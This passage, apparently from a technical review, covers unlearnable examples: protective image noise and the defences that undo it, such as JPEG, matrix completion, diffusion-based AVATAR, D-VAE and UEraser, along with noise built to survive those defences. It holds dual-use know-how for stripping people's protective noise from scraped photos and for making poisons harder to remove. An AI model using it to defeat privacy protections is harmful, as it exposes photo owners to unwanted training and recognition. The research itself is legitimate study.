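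The closest evidence comes from 14A, which also needs no labels for the pictures it alters. Pretraining raised the victim's accuracy under 14A from 41.34% to 65.70% on CIFAR-10, and a pretrained DenseNet-121 reached 74.89%. But on CIFAR-100, 14A damaged a pretrained ResNet-18 more than any older label-based method did. Pretraining is at best a partial defense, and a very weak one on pictures of house numbers.

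UC may keep some of its effect, because its noise has to move the features of a pretrained surrogate and so cannot consist only of patterns that pretrained layers ignore. But the same is true of 14A, and noise fitted to one set of pretrained weights transferred badly to others. UC's larger budget of 16/255 would also make a direct comparison difficult.

The two studies also leave out Contrastive Poisoning. The opening calculation may apply less well to a victim who continues contrastive learning from a pretrained encoder. Features suited to recognizing dogs do not fully distinguish one dog photograph from another, so noise that identifies individual pictures could still lower the loss.

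### Training for several tasks at once

A scraper may want a model for something other than classification. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a single network on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with many kinds of annotation, to perform four tasks: classifying scenes, finding keypoints, estimating depth and dividing pictures into regions. Error-minimizing noise, autoregressive noise and a method that alters single pixels changed the results about as little as random noise did. Performance barely fell even on scene classification, the kind of task these methods are designed to disrupt.

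A plausible reason is that a pattern that marks an image as "kitchen" indicates the class but not the distance to each point on the wall. The shared network must still learn from the picture itself to predict depth, and the classifier can then use those features. The other tasks would thus partly serve the same purpose as pretraining.

Ye and colleagues explain the failure by conflicts between the tasks. They measure how much the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ can change when someone shifts the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer slightly:

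$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big| ,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the shift in weights rather than in pixels. A low value means that the layer has little left to learn. Training on error-minimizing noise lowered it for a single task, but with several tasks a layer could have little to learn for one and much for another. Conflict can't be the whole explanation, because noise designed for two similar tasks, recognizing objects and recognizing scenes, failed too. Ye and colleagues suggest that the noise may also be more fragile than the content.

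Their measure also predicts damage poorly. They use it to count the layers that can still learn, then divide that number by the number for clean training. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, five of six attacks had a ratio above 1, which should mean healthy learning, yet accuracy was 5% or less for all of them.

### Noise for tasks the attacker has not seen

Noise made for classification can do some harm to other tasks. Li and colleagues applied BAIT noise from CIFAR-10 to Pascal VOC photographs, where the task is to outline objects. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes and from 65.8% to 44.6% for boats, but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles.

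Qu and colleagues instead check their generator's noise on a second task at each training step. Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights, and let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses of surrogate models for the two tasks. After a trial step for task A, the actual update follows the direction

$$-\nabla L_A(\theta)-\nabla L_B\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_A(\theta)\big)-g_{\text{flat}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step. The second term favours changes for task A that also help with task B. The last term favours settings at which small changes to the generator do little harm.

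Researchers trained one generator only on outlining objects and another on a mixture of outlining, object detection and human pose. They then altered Taskonomy images by up to 8/255 and trained a separate victim model for each task. UnSeg is an earlier generator that was not checked on a second task.

| Noise | Segmentation, overlap (%) | Scene recognition, accuracy (%) | Keypoints, error | Filling in missing areas, distance from real pictures |
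|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 71.0 | 3.1 | 59.3 |
| UnSeg, outlining only | 36.6 | 68.9 | 4.9 | 61.5 |
| Qu and colleagues, outlining only | 21.5 | 45.2 | 16.5 | 80.4 |
| UnSeg, mixed tasks | 9.2 | 61.9 | 5.5 | 62.7 |
| Qu and colleagues, mixed tasks | 7.5 | 33.0 | 22.5 | 133.2 |

Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more damage. The two methods do about equally well on segmentation, which the mixed generators had already trained on. They differ on scene recognition and on filling in missing areas, which neither generator had seen. Without the check on task B, the generator trained only on outlining would have left scene recognition at 57.0% instead of 45.2%. The same generator also damaged the training of an image generator on CIFAR-10, raising the distance between that model's output and real pictures from 3.17 to 58.61.

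Once someone has built the generator from annotated pictures, an owner can use it without labelling anything. Each victim model learned only one task, so the results don't show whether this noise would still work under the joint training that made older noise ineffective in Ye and colleagues' tests.

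## Defences against perturbed datasets

A victim who suspects faint noise in a dataset often can't tell which pictures carry it, and every picture might. Discarding outliers, which protects k-means from distant points, doesn't help when there are no clean pictures to keep. The victim can instead alter the pictures, change how the network trains on them, regenerate them with another model, or look for signs of the noise and reject the dataset.

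Most research on these defences concerns noise designed using labels. For noise aimed at contrastive learning, the main evidence comes from He and colleagues, who tested several defences against their own attack. The table gives SimCLR's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when every training image was altered.

| Defence | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.9 |
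| Mild random noise | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| Strong random noise | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Light Gaussian smoothing | 47.8 | 87.9 |
| Heavy Gaussian smoothing | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Cutout (blanking out a square) | 47.7 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial training | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 |

Without poisoning or any defence, SimCLR reaches 91.8%.

### Matrix completion

Matrix completion fills gaps in a table of numbers by assuming that the table has a simple structure. He and colleagues use it as an augmentation:

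1. Delete each pixel with a probability of 0.25.
2. Treat the remaining brightness values as a matrix, with zeros in the gaps, and split it into components by singular value decomposition. Each component is a pattern of rows multiplied by a pattern of columns, and its singular value $\sigma_k$ measures its strength.
3. Keep the strongest half of the components and discard the rest.
4. Add up the components that remain and scale the result to make up for the deleted pixels.

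If each colour of a 32-pixel-wide picture forms one matrix, there are 32 components and the reconstruction is

$$\hat X=\frac{1}{0.75}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the column and row patterns.

A small example shows how this can remove noise. Suppose one row of a picture has the values 10, 20 and 30, and the next has 20, 40 and 60. The second row is twice the first, so one component describes both. An attacker raises the 60 to 68. If the defence happens to delete that pixel, the only replacement value that lets one component describe both rows again is 60, so filling in the pixel removes the attacker's change.

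Real photographs are less regular, but their neighbouring rows look alike, so a few components hold most of the picture. Faint, irregular noise is spread over all the components, so the defence removes some of it by discarding the weak ones. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, discarding 16 of 32 components removes only about a quarter of the noise's energy (the sum of its squared values).

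The random deletions therefore probably matter too. If the program draws new deletions for each view, the reconstruction errors differ between two views of the same picture, so the noise becomes a less reliable way to match them. He and colleagues do not explain why the method works and did not test the two steps separately.

They also did not train SimCLR on clean pictures with matrix completion, so the remaining 6.2-point gap for sample-wise noise could come from surviving noise or from detail lost in the reconstruction.

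### Random noise and adversarial training

Mild random noise almost completely undoes class-wise contrastive noise but raises accuracy under sample-wise noise by only 9 points. The random noise doesn't hide either kind of pattern. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so if the attacker's pattern changes each value by 8 steps and the random noise has a standard deviation of 8 steps, correlating the picture with the pattern gives a signal about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ times as large as the variation the random noise adds.

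The random noise must instead make the pattern harder to learn. That could be enough to defeat class-wise noise, since SimCLR can't rely on it alone, but learning sample-wise noise helps the encoder more. Strong random noise gives 73.6% for both kinds, probably because it damages the pictures themselves.

At each step of adversarial training, the program searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed picture. A poisoned picture differs from its clean version by at most 8/255 per pixel, so a network that gives the same output for every picture within that distance treats the two versions alike, and what it learns from one carries over to the other.

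He and colleagues used AdvCL, a version of adversarial training for contrastive learning that adds the fine detail of each picture as an extra view and generates provisional labels to guide training. It raised accuracy under sample-wise noise to 79.3%. They attribute the remaining loss to adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy on clean data, but they give no clean-data accuracy for AdvCL. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial training on clean pictures lowers the accuracy of ordinary classifiers from 94.57% to 85.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.61% to 59.65% on CIFAR-100.

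The argument also fails if the attacker's change exceeds the distance the victim allows for. One-pixel shortcut, a label-based attack, changes one pixel in each picture by a large amount. In tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues, a classifier trained adversarially against this attack reached 9.48% accuracy, although a later study measured 40.28%.

### Augmentation against cluster-wise noise

*Unlearnable Clusters* tests four augmentations against its attack. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, Cutout blanks out a square, and Gaussian smoothing blurs the whole picture. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean Pets test pictures, which is 62.31% when the training pictures are also clean.

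| Defence | UC | UC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.21 | 4.69 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 24.26 | 18.59 |
| Mixup | 14.34 | 11.96 |
| Cutout | 12.35 | 12.29 |
| CutMix | 14.50 | 6.21 |

Smoothing helps most but recovers less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to UC. By contrast, light smoothing nearly removes class-wise contrastive noise, even though both attacks add the same pattern to every picture in a group. UC's perturbation budget is twice as large, and its generators may produce smoother patterns that survive blurring.

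The team calls these "advanced defenses", which overstates their strength. They did not try adversarial training, JPEG compression, greyscale conversion, matrix completion or any method that regenerates the images, although they mention that adversarial training removes much of the effect of error-minimizing noise. The results show that UC resists ordinary augmentation, but don't establish whether it resists stronger defences.

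### Greyscale and JPEG compression

Simple compression is cheap, and it works surprisingly well against label-based noise. Greyscale conversion cancels noise that depends on colour, while JPEG works on the fine detail. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes the steps:

1. Separate brightness from colour, and store the colour at a lower resolution.
2. Divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and express each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine (the discrete cosine transform).
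3. Divide the strength of each pattern by a constant and round to the nearest whole number.

The rounding removes much of the noise. With a constant of 20, a fine pattern of strength 6 becomes 0.3, which rounds to 0, so it disappears. A coarse pattern of strength 206 becomes 10.3, which rounds to 10, and the decoder restores it as 200.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) shows how JPEG compression affects noise meant to stop an image generator from learning a new object from a few pictures. Most pixel changes were near the maximum allowed in either direction before compression, but formed a bell curve centred near zero afterwards.

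In *The Devil's Advocate*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) tested such methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. The table also includes their own defence, AVATAR, which regenerates each picture. The separable noise comes from the method that assigns each class a corner of a cube.

| Defence | Clean pictures | Error-minimizing | Adversarial poisoning | Autoregressive | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
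| None | 94.50 | 24.85 | 7.86 | 12.09 | 10.82 |
| Gaussian blur | 94.33 | 24.08 | 8.87 | 13.39 | 11.39 |
| Greyscale | 92.89 | 92.09 | 9.57 | 35.88 | 57.13 |
| JPEG | 84.99 | 84.65 | 83.44 | 85.03 | 69.03 |
| AVATAR | 90.16 | 90.95 | 90.71 | 91.57 | 85.69 |

Converting pictures to greyscale lowers accuracy on clean data by less than 2 points and removes almost all the effect of error-minimizing noise, but it doesn't help against adversarial poisoning. JPEG compression works against all four kinds of noise but lowers clean accuracy by 9.5 points. For three of the four, models trained on compressed poisoned pictures are about as accurate as those trained on compressed clean ones, so the compression itself causes nearly all the remaining loss.

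All of this noise was made using labels. Greyscale conversion is unlikely to stop Contrastive Poisoning, because SimCLR already converts pictures to greyscale at random and the attacker designs the noise to survive it. JPEG compression is more promising, because the attacker didn't prepare for it. An attacker could do so, however, by replacing JPEG's rounding step, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reports that JPEG protects trained classifiers much less well against attacks that use such approximations.

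### Training on the hardest augmentations

In each round of training, UEraser, a defence from 2023, alters a picture in several random ways and trains the network on the version that gives the highest error. A network that relies on the noise does badly when an alteration disrupts the noise, so UEraser tends to select versions in which the noise no longer works. It uses three kinds of alteration: shuffling the colour channels, warping colours and brightness with random cloud-like patterns, and applying a random standard augmentation.

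In October 2026, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replaced the random search with a learned one, called GAA. The defender first trains a surrogate classifier $f$ on the suspect pictures until it relies on the noise. The defender then freezes the surrogate and adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a mixture $T_\theta$ of up to 18 alterations to maximize

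$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}\big(f(T_\theta(x)),y\big)-\lambda_1\lVert\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\rVert_2^2-\lambda_2\lVert T_\theta(x)-x\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards alterations that make the surrogate fail. The second penalizes large changes in the features $\phi$ of a separate network trained on ImageNet, and the third penalizes large changes in the pixels. Without these penalties, the best alteration might be to erase the picture.

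The table compares GAA with random sampling from the same alterations and with UEraser. It shows a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training pictures | GAA | Random sampling | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.57 | 94.78 | 91.93 |
| Error-minimizing | 80.00 | 77.29 | 83.88 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 80.00 | 77.29 | 88.39 |
| SEP | 78.06 | 70.76 | 89.74 |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34 | 90.44 | 89.66 |
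| NTGA | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| Autoregressive | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |

GAA reduces accuracy on clean images the least, but UEraser outperforms it on all six kinds of noise. For both GAA and random sampling, the figures for error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisoning are identical, which may be a copying error.

Dang and colleagues trained GAA's surrogate on error-minimizing noise, and GAA did worst against the noise that differed most from it. When they trained the surrogate on NTGA noise instead, accuracy for that noise rose from 54.95% to 85.88%. This matched test is more realistic, because a real victim would train the surrogate on the suspect dataset itself, but they ran it for only two kinds of noise.

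UEraser's results also vary. Its accuracy averages about 89% over these six kinds of noise, but only 65.06% over eight kinds in the tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues. In those tests, its accuracy was 3.82% for error-minimizing noise on a 100-class ImageNet subset. The length of training may explain part of the difference on CIFAR-10, since Dang and colleagues trained for 200 passes and describe this as a main drawback of UEraser.

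Neither study tested label-free noise, and both defences use the victim's labels to find the hardest alteration. A version for contrastive learning could instead use alterations that raise the contrastive loss, but it would need a safeguard against choosing views that share no content.

### Regenerating the pictures

AVATAR uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step. The defender first adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the suspect picture $\tilde x$:

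$$\bar x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\,\varepsilon .$$

The diffusion model then removes noise over $t^*$ steps to produce a clean-looking picture. If $\alpha_{t^*}=0.9$ and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the attacker's noise shrinks to at most 0.06, while the added Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The model removes both because neither looks like part of a natural photograph. Too few steps leave the attacker's noise in the picture, but too many may make the dog unrecognisable.

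As the compression table shows, AVATAR brought accuracy to between 85.69% and 91.57% for the four kinds of noise and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 4 points. It was less reliable on a 100-class ImageNet subset, where it raised accuracy from 1.78% to 72.84% for error-minimizing noise, but only from 13.28% to 39.79% for a version of that noise designed to resist adversarial training.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of the regenerated picture $\bar x_0$ compared with the clean one, $x$. If $t^*$ is in a suitable range, which depends on the size of the attacker's noise, then

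$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\bar x_0-x\rVert^2\big]\le 2(\mu+1)\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_0-x\rVert^2\big],\quad\mu>0 .$$

Their theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that imperceptible noise cannot protect personal data. If $x_0$ is a random picture from the model's distribution, as elsewhere in their paper, then replacing $x$ with an unrelated picture gives an error of $\Delta$, which is less than half the theorem's limit. The case for AVATAR therefore depends on the experiments.

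*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) objects that earlier purification methods assume access to clean data for training the diffusion model, which a scraper lacks when the images carry protective noise. Dolatabadi and colleagues partly answer this objection. AVATAR worked about as well with a diffusion model trained on small ImageNet pictures as with one trained on CIFAR-10. A model trained on CIFAR-100 did worse but still beat greyscale conversion and JPEG compression. A scraper can therefore clean one set of photographs with a model trained on another, as long as the two sets are reasonably similar.

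The D-VAE method of Yu, Wang and colleagues needs no outside data. It builds on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. A tight limit on the code forces the network to leave something out, and they found that it loses the attacker's noise sooner than the content. Classifiers trained on the rebuilt pictures did better than those trained on JPEG-compressed pictures of similar quality.

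D-VAE also tries to predict the noise. A second decoder combines the code with a vector learned for the picture's class and outputs an estimate $\hat p$ of the noise. The network minimizes

$$\sum_{x}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lVert(x-\hat x)-\hat p\rVert_2^2+\lambda\max(\text{KL},k),$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt picture, KL measures how much information the code carries, and $k$ is the target for that amount. The defender uses the network in three steps:

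1. Train it with a low $k$, estimate the noise in every picture and subtract it.
2. Train a new network on the results with a higher $k$, and subtract its estimates too.
3. Pass the pictures through the second network once more and keep the rebuilt versions.

The next table comes from the same team's comparison on CIFAR-10. The last column averages over eight kinds of label-based noise.

| Defence | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures, average |
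|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57 | 15.69 |
| Greyscale | 92.74 | 38.29 |
| UEraser | 92.27 | 65.06 |
| Adversarial training | 85.17 | 74.68 |
| JPEG | 85.47 | 82.64 |
| AVATAR | 89.61 | 84.67 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 90.01 |

In a comparison run by its designers, D-VAE did best on poisoned images and reduced accuracy only slightly on clean ones. It also did better when they doubled the budget for most kinds of noise to 16/255, the level UC uses. Over five kinds of stronger noise, D-VAE averaged 87.63% accuracy and AVATAR 71.59%.

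Neither AVATAR nor D-VAE has a reported test on label-free noise, and Yu, Wang and colleagues leave noise aimed at unsupervised learning to future work. AVATAR may well work against label-free noise, because it doesn't use labels and its procedure doesn't depend on how the attacker designed the noise. D-VAE's noise estimate does depend on labels, because it assumes that pictures in a class carry similar noise, which isn't true of sample-wise contrastive noise.

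The third step, rebuilding the pictures, may still work without labels, because the part of the network that does it takes no labels as input. For two kinds of noise, the defence depends almost entirely on this step. Removing it lowered accuracy from 90.48% to 23.02% for adversarial poisoning and from 91.77% to 14.23% for autoregressive noise. Testing a label-free version of D-VAE would be fairly simple.

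### Detecting a perturbed dataset

Many detection methods check whether a dataset is too easy to learn. Even a linear network can fit many poisoned datasets, so a victim could train a very simple classifier and suspect poisoning if it made almost no training errors.

This test may miss sample-wise contrastive noise, which isn't linearly separable by class and so doesn't help a simple classifier predict the labels. A victim without labels can't run the test.

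Contrastive noise leaves a different trace, a wide alignment gap between clean and poisoned pictures. Wang and colleagues measured this gap at 0.55, against 0.12 or less for most label-based noise. A victim with a few clean pictures could measure it after training SimCLR on the suspect data. Wang and colleagues used the gap to explain the attacks and did not test it as a detector, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The test would also be less sensitive to adversarial poisoning, which produces a much smaller gap.

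Cluster-wise noise may be easier to expose, because averaging reveals a shared pattern, as it does for class-wise noise. In an average of 400 pictures from one cluster, UC's pattern could be up to about five times as strong as the remaining variation. The victim would first have to group the pictures that share a pattern, perhaps by clustering them with CLIP.

When only some pictures carry noise, D-VAE can help find them. The defender adds the estimated noise to every picture and trains a classifier on the result. This classifier relies on the noise, so it does well on the original pictures that carry noise and badly on the clean ones. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method found nearly every picture with error-minimizing or separable noise. However, only 47.2% of the pictures it flagged for separable noise were poisoned, so it would flag about 21,000 pictures to find 10,000. These false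 alarms do little harm if the defender purifies the flagged pictures instead of deleting them. After purification, accuracy was above 93% for both kinds of noise.

D-VAE can also help an attacker. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained it on 500 images containing error-minimizing noise, then used it to generate noise for the rest of CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on the resulting images reached an accuracy of 10.09%.

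### Noise built to survive defences

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DUNE, which combines two kinds of noise so that a defence against one leaves the other in place. The first is fine noise of up to 8/255. The second adds a constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, giving all pictures in a class the same slight tint. The attacker designs both to make five trained classifiers predict the class three places after the correct one in the list of classes. This requires labels, so DUNE is not label-free.

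A tint survives JPEG compression because it changes only the average of each block, which JPEG preserves well. Greyscale conversion largely removes the tint but not the fine noise. The table gives a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two noise columns are for simpler versions that use one classifier instead of five.

| Defence | Fine noise only | Tint only | Full DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
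| None | 28.59 | 32.41 | 12.54 |
| Adversarial training | 78.91 | 42.47 | 24.41 |
| Greyscale | 18.68 | 70.93 | 11.85 |
| JPEG | 80.66 | 47.25 | 31.18 |

In the main comparison, accuracy against DUNE was 19.55% with UEraser and 57.49% with a diffusion-based purifier, the best of seven defences. Average accuracy across the seven defences and undefended training was 23.29% for DUNE, compared with 39.58% for the next most resistant of twelve other kinds of noise.

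Part of this advantage comes from changing the pictures more. The 8/255 limit covers only the fine noise, while measures of picture quality restrict the tint. A fairer test would allow every attack the same total change.

A victim who knows about the tint can use a better defence, which adjusts each colour channel by that picture's own statistics and then applies JPEG. Subtracting a picture's average colour exactly cancels a constant tint, except in pixels that had already reached the limit. This defence raised accuracy to 67.97%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues present the result as a success for the attack, because accuracy was near 80% when the same defence was applied to other noise. But these two steps take little computation, and they made a nearly useless dataset moderately useful.

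A label-free attacker could also prepare for defences by adding matrix completion or an approximation of JPEG compression to the augmentations used to design contrastive noise. Each addition restricts the noise further, so the attack may become weaker or need a larger perturbation budget.

### Whether protective noise can last

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that no noise can protect photographs against all future countermeasures once people have shared them. The order of events supports this, because the scraper can keep the photographs, wait for better purifiers and try several. The scraper needs only a small set of clean labelled photographs to see which purifier works.

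Purification results for label-based noise contradict the survey by Li and colleagues, which describes the disruption from unlearnable data as often irrevocable. There is much less evidence about label-free noise. Matrix completion undoes most of the damage from Contrastive Poisoning in one test on small images, and UC has been tested only against ordinary augmentations. Its resistance to those gives a data owner little reason for confidence, since error-minimizing noise also resists blurring but fails against JPEG compression.

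Noise can still make someone's pictures harder to use. AVATAR has to run a large network many times for every picture, which would take a lot of computation for a dataset of billions, and people who scrape carelessly may not check for noise. But JPEG compression takes very little computation, and many websites compress uploaded photographs automatically. The settings that work best as a defence visibly degrade the picture, so the milder compression on a website may remove less of the noise.

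How useful a delay is depends on the pictures. A shop's photographs of this year's products lose most of their value within a few seasons, so noise that works for two years may be enough. Faces change slowly, so a company that scraped someone's portrait today could still use it to recognize them if a purifier appeared in five years.
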